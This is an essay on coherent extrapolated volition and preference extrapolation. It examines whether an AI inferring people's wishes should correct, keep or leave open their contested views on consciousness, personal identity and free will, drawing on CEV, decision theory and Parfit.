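# Contested Philosophical Views in Preference Extrapolation: Errors to Correct or Values to Keep

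## What preference extrapolation is and where philosophical views enter it

Preference extrapolation means working out what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as fuller knowledge or more time to think, and using the answer to guide action. People do this for one another constantly. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety and mathematics, gives an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Someone asks a friend for orange juice, but the friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that instead, guessing that the person would have asked for it after looking inside. Moral philosophers have long used the same idea to define what is good for a person. Some AI researchers have proposed it as a goal for very capable machines, because a machine that followed a badly worded request to the letter could do great harm.

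The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but fail to help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

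CEV extends this treatment to all of humanity and adds other improvements to supplying a missing fact. It asks what people would want if they knew more, as Fred would if he saw into the boxes, and if they thought faster, which covers the better plan someone would have found with another week's thought. It also asks what they would want if they were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact Fred simply hates him and hopes to outgrow hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, since a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. The last condition is that people should have "grown up farther together", so that the model includes their influence on one another instead of treating each person as deciding alone.

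A later wording on Arbital puts more weight on self-knowledge. In this version, people would know everything the AI knew, would have considered all the arguments, and would have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Arbital's example is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is goodness of heart. If the campaigner read a printout of their emotions, they would see a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and the campaign would lose its appeal.

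The word "coherent" adds the requirement that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky measures agreement by how strongly and consistently people hold a wish as well as by how many hold it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing something about. Nearly everyone, extrapolated, would presumably object to being turned into paperclips, while people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so an AI following CEV would prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky had doubts about these weighting rules before he finished the essay, and he meant CEV to be a starting procedure that could rewrite or replace itself if extrapolated humanity wanted that.

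### Alfred's robot dog

Fred is wrong about a plain fact that anyone could check by opening the box. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a case that looks equally simple but is closer to philosophy. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, so he takes it to the park. But Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does. His mistake is about means, because he wants to make a conscious animal happy and the trips to the park don't do that.

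Hardly anyone objects to correcting Alfred. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, points out that even orthodox Humeans, who hold that no rational principle governs what people desire, reject desires with misinformed content. Jian thinks these two commitments are in tension, because rejecting misinformed desires requires a rational principle about desire. But Alfred's case is not typical. Carlsmith gives eight examples of attitudes that idealization is supposed to correct, including sadistic wishes, circular preferences and moral theories with implications their holder has not noticed, and judges that Alfred's is basically the only straightforward mistake about means.

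Suppose instead that the aliens built Doggo's control system to reproduce in silicon the causal organization of a living dog's brain, part for part, and gave Alfred the blueprints. He has studied them and can explain every wag of Doggo's tail. He believes that Doggo is conscious, because he thinks consciousness depends on how a brain is organized and not on what it is made of. His neighbour has read the same blueprints but believes that only living tissue can feel anything, and no measurement of the robot would settle their disagreement.

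Now an AI has to give Alfred what he would want if he knew more. If "knowing more" covers only undisputed facts, Alfred already knows them and his wish stays the same. If it includes the correct theory of consciousness, the AI has to supply that theory, and the result for Doggo depends on who or what judged it correct. The AI could instead model Alfred hearing every argument on the subject and use the view he reaches, in which case the result depends on how he responds to arguments that haven't produced agreement among experts. The instruction could mean any of these. Arbital acknowledges that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden".

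One reply is that people can agree on a method when they disagree about the answer. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that reasons from evidence by the rules of probability and favours simpler hypotheses. This works well for electrons, but it is less clear that Alfred and his neighbour share a method for judging whether Doggo has feelings, because they disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Alfred takes the robot's behaviour and organization as good evidence of feeling, while his neighbour takes them as evidence that the aliens are good at copying dogs. A much more intelligent reasoner might still find an argument that both would accept, and then Alfred's case would be like Fred's again. But a designer cannot count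 on this, and has to say what the AI should do in the meantime.

The same question comes up in the extrapolation process itself. To predict what people would want, an AI has to model them, and a detailed enough model might itself be a person. Yudkowsky considered requiring that the simulations not be sentient, but worried that this might bias the results or block the extrapolation on particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient. So a designer may need a working view of consciousness before running the first extrapolation.

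### The views in dispute

A contested philosophical view is a belief about consciousness, personal identity or free will on which experts still disagree. Many ordinary preferences depend on such beliefs, which people often haven't put into words.

Consciousness here means what it is like to have an experience, such as tasting lemonade or being in pain. Dualists hold that it is something beyond the physical, so a complete physical description of a brain would leave it out. On their view, Alfred's blueprints can't tell him whether Doggo is conscious unless he also knows which physical systems have experiences. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, such as being set off by injury and leading to distress and avoidance. A silicon dog with the right organization would therefore have the state too. Illusionists deny that experience, as people usually conceive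 of it, exists. They hold that the brain represents itself as having private, indescribable qualities, and that we need to explain why it does so. An illusionist would tell Alfred that living dogs also lack what he is looking for in Doggo, and that he should restate what he cares about.

Theories of personal identity try to explain what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Some philosophers believe in a further fact, such as a soul, beyond physical or psychological continuity. On the bodily or biological view, a person lasts as long as a particular living body does. On the psychological view, a person lasts through continuity of memory, character and intention, which could in principle pass to a new body. Reductionists say that a person's existence over time just consists in physical or psychological connections like these. Many add that once all the connections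 are known, the question "but will it be me?" may have no further answer. A dying patient offered a brain scan and a digital copy has reason to accept on the psychological view, at least if the copy would be conscious, but little reason on the bodily view.

The dispute over free will is largely about whether people can act freely, and be responsible for what they do, if earlier causes determine every choice. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) say this is impossible, but that some human choices are undetermined and free. Compatibilists say a determined choice can still be free if it comes from the person's own reasoning and wishes, without compulsion, whatever caused them. Sceptics think nobody has the kind of freedom that would make blame or punishment deserved. Someone who wants an attacker to suffer simply because the attacker has earned it is assuming that people do have this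 kind of freedom.

### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers on these questions in the autumn of 2020. Of the 7,685 people it invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The rounded figures below are from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and show the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so rows can add up to more than 100%.

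| Question | Accept or lean towards | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5%, other 29% | 1,020 |
| Personal identity | psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15%, other 32% | 1,615 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11%, other 14% | 1,758 |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter | survival 35%, death 40%, other 26% | 1,575 |
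| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | survival 27%, death 54%, other 19% | 1,016 |

Among the answers on consciousness, identity theorists equate experiences with particular kinds of brain state, panpsychists hold that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and eliminativists deny that consciousness exists, so eliminativism is the closest option on the list to illusionism.

Among the theories of consciousness, personal identity and free will, only compatibilism has majority support. A designer who corrected everyone's beliefs to the most popular theory of consciousness would be giving them a theory that two-thirds of these respondents did not endorse. People who agree on a theory may also disagree about how it applies to particular cases. The psychological view of identity has 44% support, yet only 27% think that a person would survive the move to a digital emulation. The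 comparison is rough because the two questions had different numbers of respondents. One likely reason for the gap is that some people who tie identity to psychology doubt that an emulation would have any experiences. If so, a preference about uploading depends on contested views about both identity and consciousness. PhilPapers found that 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it or leaned against it.

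The survey has limits as a guide to expert opinion. More than half the respondents worked in the United States, and about four in five identified with the analytic tradition. The survey also went to philosophers in general, so most of those who answered on consciousness were presumably not specialists in it. These limits do not make the disagreement look smaller, and it seems to be persisting. Among philosophers who had also answered a similar survey in 2009, support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points.

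### Correct, keep or leave open

An AI extrapolating a person's preferences can treat a contested view in three ways. It can correct the view, which means replacing it with the one judged true and then working out what the person would want. It can keep the view, holding it fixed because it is part of what the person values. Or it can leave the view open, so that it does not settle the question on the person's behalf, and either try to act in a way that does not depend on the answer or wait for a decision from someone with a better claim to make it.

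Suppose that Doggo's battery is failing, and Alfred's AI can pay either for a new one or for the care of a living dog at a shelter. If the AI corrects philosophical errors and judges that only living tissue can feel, it gives the money to the shelter. If it corrects errors but judges that functionalism is true, it finds no error in Alfred's view and buys the battery. An AI that keeps his view also buys the battery, because it treats his way of seeing Doggo as part of what he cares about and does not ask whether it is true. An AI that leaves the question open might ask Alfred, or look for a cheap way to keep Doggo running while the argument continues. Correction can also take different forms. If the old object of a value does not exist in the better theory, the AI may attach the value to something similar in that theory (remapping) or work it out afresh from the feelings behind it (rewinding).

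Any extrapolation of Alfred's wishes must assume that he keeps his current belief about whether Doggo feels anything, that he has a different belief supplied by the AI, or that he is undecided. Leaving the question open is also a choice, because Doggo's batteries will run down. If the AI waits too long, it will have let Doggo stop, as it would have done if it were sure that Doggo felt nothing.

A designer cannot avoid the choice entirely by letting extrapolated people say how they want their philosophical views treated. CEV is meant to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, but the people consulted must already have been extrapolated in some way, with their views on consciousness corrected, kept or left open for that first round. Yudkowsky recognized that a procedure cannot start from its own result, so the programmers have to supply a starting definition, and he wrote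 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He did not know whether different reasonable starting points would lead to much the same outcome or to different stable ones, and he accepted either so long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That condition is harder to check when views about consciousness and identity are contested, because those views bear on which beings can have a good life at all and on whether the people who end up there are the same people who started.

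## Finding which preferences depend on a philosophical view

How an AI treats Alfred's view of consciousness matters only for the preferences that depend on that view. His wish to buy Doggo a new battery probably depends on it, since he thinks Doggo enjoys being switched on, but his wish to keep Doggo off the sofa probably doesn't. So before deciding how the AI should treat the view, a designer has to find the dependent preferences, meaning those a person would give up or change if they stopped holding the view.

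The simplest method is to ask the person. Alfred's AI could ask him whether he would still want the battery if only living tissue could feel. If he would, the AI can buy it without deciding whether to correct his view or keep it. If he wouldn't, the wish depends on the view, and the AI has to make that decision.

A formula from the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the test more exact. It divides the value someone places on an outcome into what they value for its own sake and what they value for its expected effects. With a single effect x, the value of an outcome o comes to

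V(o) = r(o) + [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The second part is the difference o makes to the chance of x, multiplied by how much the person cares about x. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she thinks it will make flu less likely. If she came to think it made no difference, the two probabilities would be equal, the second part would be zero, and she would have no reason left to want the injection. For Alfred, x is that Doggo is happy. His neighbour thinks there is no chance of this with or without a battery, so the AI can set both probabilities to zero and see what remains. Alfred might still want a moving robot for company, in which case his wish would weaken but not disappear.

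The question also has to name an alternative, because "Suppose functionalism is false" leaves open what Alfred should suppose instead. If only living tissue can feel, Doggo feels nothing, but some dualists would allow that a silicon dog has experiences. Alfred might still want the battery if he became a dualist, but not if he adopted his neighbour's view, so the AI may have to ask about several alternatives.

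### Problems with asking

Alfred's answer is a forecast of how he would feel without a view he still holds, and it could be wrong. He might say he would stop caring about Doggo but keep buying batteries out of affection after losing the belief, or say he would always care and then lose interest within a week. People have little practice at this kind of forecast, because few have changed their minds about consciousness or personal identity and then noticed what happened to their other wishes.

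Asking about a preference can also create it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier psychological work on preferences that people form while being asked about them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Alfred may never have thought about Doggo without feelings, and may form a preference on the spot that depends on whether the AI has just asked him about loneliness or money. Forcing an answer makes this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who must choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to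 an AI, since they may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. The AI would then conclude that Alfred has a definite preference but often makes mistakes, when he has no preference yet.

Some people cannot imagine the alternative. Someone who thinks it makes no sense for a digital copy to be them may find "suppose the copy would be you" as incoherent as "suppose seven were even". The AI could describe the result instead of the theory, and ask them to suppose that they will wake up as the emulation just as surely as they will wake up tomorrow. But they may then imagine a soul moving to the computer, rather than the psychological view of identity that the AI wanted to test.

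### Two explanations of one refusal

A designer who distrusts the answers might prefer to watch what people do. De Font-Reaulx describes the usual difficulty, which is that different preferences and beliefs can lead to the same action. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and has misread the label. An observer can find out which by waiting until Ben opens the can. When a choice depends on a contested philosophical view, later events rarely show the person that they were wrong.

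Suppose someone refuses an offer to scan their brain and continue their life as a digital emulation. They value staying biological at 40 and an emulation that would not be them at 0. Two models explain the refusal equally well.

| | Chance that uploading preserves them | Value of surviving as an upload | Value of uploading now | Value of uploading if sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
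| Model B | 0.9 | about 11 | 10 | about 11 |

Uploading scores 10 on both models and refusing scores 40, so the person refuses. If an AI judges that uploading certainly preserves people and corrects the person's belief, the person values uploading at 100 under model A and accepts. Under model B, the value rises only from 10 to about 11, and the person still refuses. The refusal is therefore a dependent preference only under model A. Under model B, the person already thinks they would probably survive but doesn't care much for life as an upload.

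Offering more choices of the ordinary kind won't distinguish the two models. If the clinic offers a coin toss between uploading and staying biological, the offer is worth half of 10 plus half of 40, or 25, on both models, and they agree at any other odds too. The models would disagree about an upload that goes ahead only if it would preserve the person. If it would, accepting the offer gives the person 100 instead of 40 on model A, and 11 instead of 40 on model B. Otherwise the person stays biological whether or not they accept. But nobody can actually make this offer, because nobody knows how to check whether an upload would preserve the person. The AI can only ask the person to imagine the offer, which amounts to repeating the dependence test, with all the problems of asking.

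### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists know a general version of this difficulty. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to find out what people believe from the bets they accept. Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they were maximizing the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)). Here s stands for each way the world might be, p(s) for its probability, and u(f(s)) for the utility of what option f would bring about in that case. The theorem seems to allow only one set of probabilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, undoes this in one line. Take any other probabilities q, all above zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s):

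p(s) × u(f(s)) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s))

Every option keeps the same total, so the new beliefs and utilities predict the same choices as the old ones. The new utilities are state-dependent, meaning the same prize can be worth more in one state of the world than in another. To get a single answer, a theorist has to rule such utilities out. Karni (1996) argues in *Probabilities and Beliefs* that ruling them out is a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply.

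Baccelli gives an example that goes back to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in which the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the event in question. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if it rains tomorrow and half a euro if it stays dry. Someone is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it rains and winning 100 dollars if it stays dry. If dollars are equally valuable to them in any weather, they think the chance of rain is one half. At these exchange rates, they are also indifferent between 100 euros if it rains and 50 euros if it stays dry, so they think the chance of rain is one third if euros are equally valuable to them in any weather.

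The two-model example is easier than this in one way. Bets on personal identity would separate model A from model B if someone could settle them, because a prize of 40, paid only if uploading preserves people, would be worth 4 on model A and 36 on model B. Baccelli's rescaling produces a model C that even those bets could not separate from A. Model C keeps B's 0.9 belief that uploading preserves people. On model C, staying biological is worth about 4 if that belief is true and 360 if it's false, and surviving as an upload is worth about 11. This is a recognizable attitude, since a person could treasure their body if nothing can replace it and care little for it if a copy would do.

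Models A and C both predict that the person would want to upload if they were certain that uploading preserved them, since uploading is then worth 100 against 40 on model A and 11 against 4 on model C. But if the AI moves the belief to 0.5, the models disagree. Uploading is worth 50 against 40 on model A, so the person accepts, and about 6 against 182 on model C, so they refuse. This case is likely to arise, because a designer who is unsure which theory of identity is true would presumably correct people's beliefs to something short of certainty.

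Some decision theorists have argued that choices can reveal a person's beliefs about an event only if the person can influence it. Baccelli shows that influence isn't strictly necessary when people depart from expected utility in certain ways, but this result still relies on restricting how their utilities may vary, and the problem remains within ordinary expected utility. Influence can't help with uploading, because nobody can make the psychological view of identity more likely to be true.

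Another approach is to add hypothetical choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses what the person would prefer if the states had stipulated probabilities, and requires their actual preferences to be consistent with these hypothetical ones. This amounts to a dependence test with numerical probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) objects that the stipulated probabilities are arbitrary, so the method does not guarantee a unique answer, but defends a related method that does.

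Some theorists would reply that nothing is missing, because beliefs and utilities are only a convenient summary of choices. On that view, models A, B and C describe the same person, and there is no fact about what correcting the belief would do. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, holds instead that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Preference extrapolation seems to need something like this position, because if there were no fact about what someone believes apart from what they choose, an AI could not correct their beliefs while keeping their values.

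Economists and computer scientists who estimate preferences from behaviour have to get around this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods, which try to recover a person's rewards, their beliefs about what will happen, and how much they discount the future. With ten possible states and three possible actions, the paper's formula implies 321 unknowns, while perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only 20 numbers. A common remedy is to assume that people's beliefs are correct. This is often reasonable for car buyers, but with contested philosophical views it decides the question in advance. If uploading does preserve people, researchers using this remedy will assume that the person knows this and conclude that they value life as an upload at 10. They would count every philosophical mistake as a value in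 this way, and so would find none to correct.

### Planners and rewards

So far the person has been good at getting what they want, given what they believe. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, so an observer could explain their behaviour in many more ways. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict what the person would do in every situation.

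Even then, the person could have any reward function, because for any reward and any behaviour, some planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. Without some assumption about the planner, the AI therefore can't infer anything about the reward, and whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

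- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces their actual behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and their planner picks whatever gives the most reward at once.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and their planner always picks what gives the least reward.

The first of these pairs implies that the person who refuses has no wishes about uploading, the second that they value refusing, and the third that they want to be uploaded but always act against their own wishes. An AI that adopted the second pair would never find an error in anyone, so it would keep every philosophical view.

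Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, does not help to identify the right planner and reward. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward that together reproduce a person's behaviour must contain all the information in that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot even distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is very short.

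Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair most people would call sensible is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include the exact strength of every bias and account for why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also reflects judgments about rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person.

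Physicists can ignore the same kind of ambiguity. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could rule out the angels, but the choice between the theories hardly matters because both make the same predictions. Different explanations of behaviour can also make the same predictions, but the choice between them matters a great deal once an AI acts on one. A commenter on the post points out that, under one account of human error, people secretly want heroin and fail to take it by mistake.

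Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. Nobody can deduce such an assumption from observation. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. People often judge one another's wishes and mistakes similarly, so they must already share such assumptions.

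Weak assumptions are enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. For instance, assuming that people usually do fairly well by their own standards rules out the perverse planner. But that assumption doesn't distinguish between models A and B, because the people in both do as well as they can. The thought that an upload would be someone else is a belief the AI can correct if it belongs to the planner, but something to keep if it belongs to the reward. No amount of behaviour can settle which it is, so a designer needs something else that bears directly on the philosophical view.

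### Evidence beyond choices

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that applies here. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person, but the person's preferred action differs between them. Any procedure that relies on those records gives the same answers in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. The proof leaves three options: reliable statements by the person, interventions, and justified limits on which worlds are possible.

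It would help a lot if the person also stated their beliefs. If an AI knows that the person values uploading at 10, it can divide by their confidence in surviving to find how much they value surviving as an upload. With a confidence of 0.1 the answer is 100, and with 0.9 it is about 11. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper on AI training, covers the general case. It works out how much can be learned about a person's values from their feedback, given a known model of their beliefs, and when no ambiguity remains.

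The person doesn't need to give an exact confidence, only to say whether it is below 0.25. If it is, they value surviving as an upload at more than 40, so they would accept once their belief was corrected to certainty. But people don't usually think about personal identity in percentages. Someone who says "I doubt it would be me" could have a confidence of 0.1 and accept after correction, or 0.4 and still refuse.

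How someone reasons may be better evidence than a number. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to call. She may want Bob's money and trust her cards, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and trust his confident manner. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Anyone who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which motive she had by whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

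In the same way, someone who refuses uploading because "the scan would wake up and I'd be dead" sounds like model A, and someone who says "I'd be there, but with nothing to touch or eat" sounds like model B. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the observer correctly interprets the parts of the reasoning. This is difficult with identity, because "it wouldn't be me" can express a theory of survival, but people also say it about changing careers. Armstrong's later agenda for synthesizing a person's preferences also uses that person's mental models.

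In an intervention, researchers change a belief and observe what happens to the preference. Dandekar and colleagues did this with people choosing between examples of an AI agent's behaviour, as developers have people do to train AI systems. Priming changed what participants believed about the agent's abilities, and their preferences changed significantly. Such a change can be sensible. In one of their examples, a short route along a cliff edge is better than a long safe one only if the car can be trusted to stay on the road. Psychologists have used a similar method to study whether weakening belief in free will changes how much punishment people want. But an experiment that changes a philosophical view may also change the person's values directly, and the new preference doesn't show which change caused it.

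Much of the recent work on inferring beliefs and values together relies on cases where researchers already know one of them. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, which was possible because the players presumably wanted to win. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends studying people on tasks with known or labelled rewards and using the results to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models' choices in repeated games to estimate their preferences together with flaws such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat moves. It has to specify in advance which flaws are possible.

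*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working dependence test. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places, some of which the pedestrians wrongly believed were closed. The network estimates each pedestrian's beliefs and desires separately and uses both to predict where they will go. A researcher can then edit a belief, leave the desires alone, and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed did lower the predicted probability that a pedestrian would go there, though in a complex way. But the network was given the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires as labels during training, and the researchers say they have not shown that behaviour alone would reveal them. Nobody has such labels for people's views on consciousness or identity.

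Preferences are even harder to trace to a philosophical view when people are still making up their minds. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents who are still learning to act well, and assumes only that their choices approach the best available over time. An observer can then infer which action they most prefer in each situation but, in general, not how they rank the others. The observer would learn that the person prefers to stay biological, but little about why.

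A person's other preferences are also evidence. De Font-Reaulx suggests inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if Miriam wants to avoid flu, we can infer that she would like the vaccine. Suppose the person who refuses uploading would happily use a teletransporter that destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter. They evidently don't think survival requires keeping the same body, so if they have low confidence that they would survive as an upload, there must be another reason, perhaps a doubt that computers can be conscious. If they also expect digital minds to have feelings, model B looks more likely. This inference assumes that they apply the same theory of identity to teletransportation and uploading, and many people have probably never compared the two.

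## How a philosophical view can fail, and the repair for each failure

Suppose Alfred's AI has found that he wants the new battery only because he thinks Doggo is conscious. Before correcting this view, the AI has to identify what, if anything, is wrong with it, because each diagnosis calls for a different repair. Fred's mistake about the diamond was simply that he picked the wrong box, but Alfred could be mistaken in several ways. Perhaps nothing is conscious, or consciousness exists but is not what he thinks it is. Perhaps the question of whether Doggo is conscious has no answer. Alfred and his neighbour may agree about Doggo and differ only over how to use the word "conscious". It is also possible that there is a true answer nobody has found yet, and Alfred may be right.

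| Diagnosis | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute is about words | Whether Pluto is a planet | Drop the word and find out what the person cares about |
| The question has no determinate answer | Whether a patient survives when surgeons replace half their cells | Describe what will happen and ask what the person wants |
| The question is real and still open | Whether physics leaves anything out | None yet |
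| The thing exists, but the view is wrong about its nature | Stars, which people once placed in celestial spheres | Remap the value to the thing as it really is |
| The thing does not exist | Caloric, a fluid that people once thought was heat | Rewind to the feelings that came before the theory, or give up the value |

### Disputes about words

A verbal dispute is the easiest to repair, because the only mistake is about language. In the standard example, from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and onlookers argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The onlookers can settle the argument by separating these two meanings.

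*Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a test for whether a dispute is merely about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a remaining disagreement that explains at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not merely verbal, and they can argue about that disagreement instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, astronomers discussing Pluto without the word "planet" have little left to disagree about.

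The same sentence about free will can express a real dispute between two people and a verbal one between two others. If a compatibilist and an incompatibilist can't use the term "free will", they might still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in a world where earlier causes determine every choice, and then their dispute is real. But they might agree that people in such a world have some responsibility, though not enough to deserve retribution. In that case they differ only over whether to call that much responsibility "free will".

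When two sides of a dispute define a word differently, Chalmers replaces it with numbered words. "Freedom1" might mean the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom2" the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. An AI could do the same for someone who wants to live in a society of free people. It would ask which of the two they want, without having to decide which is really freedom.

But dropping a word can lose part of a preference. Chalmers points out that laws and contracts depend on words, and that a word such as "torture" affects how people regard an act. A couple who want the state to call their union a marriage may not be satisfied with an equivalent contract under another name.

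The test stops working when people have no other words for what they disagree about. Alfred and his neighbour agree about the blueprints and about every movement Doggo makes. Without the word "conscious", Alfred can say that Doggo has feelings, or that there is something it is like to be Doggo, but these only repeat the claim. If he gives those up too, he can't state the disagreement. Chalmers thinks such a dispute can still be real, because some concepts, which he calls bedrock concepts, are so basic that nobody can explain them in other terms. His candidates are consciousness, the moral "ought" and existence.

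Not everyone would accept consciousness as bedrock. Someone who thinks consciousness is just a matter of functions, such as telling things apart and reporting on them, would expect any real disagreement about it to involve a disagreement about those functions. Alfred and his neighbour don't disagree about the functions, so on this view they are arguing about a word. The test can't settle who is right, because how to interpret its result depends on one's theory of consciousness.

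### Questions without an answer

Some questions seem to be about a deep fact but have no answer to find. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, imagines a series of operations that replace more and more of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. If the surgeons replace none, the person who wakes up is the patient. If they replace every cell at once, many people would say that the patient has died and a replica has woken up. If both are right, there must be some set of cells that the surgeons can replace without killing the patient, even though replacing just a few more would kill them. Parfit finds this hard to believe. He adds that nobody could find the borderline, because whoever wakes up will think they are the patient.

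Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question "Will it be me?" is empty. It has no answer, and someone who knew all the physical and psychological facts would know the full truth about what happened. "That was me" and "that was someone just like me" would describe the same events. He compares this to knowing that several trees are growing together on a hill and then learning that there is a copse there, which adds to our knowledge of the word "copse" but not of the trees.

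If uploading is a case like this, an AI would be making a mistake if it corrected someone's belief to either "the upload would be you" or "the upload would be someone else". In model A of the refusal to upload, the person gave themselves a 10% chance of surviving. If the question is empty, there is no fact for the 10% to be about, so raising it to 100% would not make the person better informed. The AI could instead describe how much of the person's memory, character and body would carry over, and ask how much they want a future like that. This repair does not require the person to accept Parfit's further claim that identity is not what matters in survival.

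Most actual questions about identity are not empty. Patients who ask whether they are about to die are usually unsure of an ordinary fact, namely whether their brain will go on working. Judging a question about identity to be empty also depends on a contested view. If each person were a soul whose existence is all or nothing, "Will it be me?" would always have an answer. Parfit thinks this might have been true but sees no good evidence for it, though a minority of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured a further-fact view. An AI that treats the question as empty therefore rejects a view that some of the people it serves may hold.

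In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), Parfit withdrew part of this position, the claim that a full description of reality could leave people out, though he still held that some questions about identity are empty. The philosopher Quassim Cassam had pointed out that nobody can fully describe a thought people have about themselves without saying whom it is about. The same is true of many preferences. Alfred wants to look after Doggo himself, so a list of bodies and experiences that didn't mention Alfred would omit part of what he wants. In *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, Suikkanen raises the related difficulty that the ethical theories Parfit later defended seem to need the determinate notion of identity he had argued against.

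### Questions that remain open

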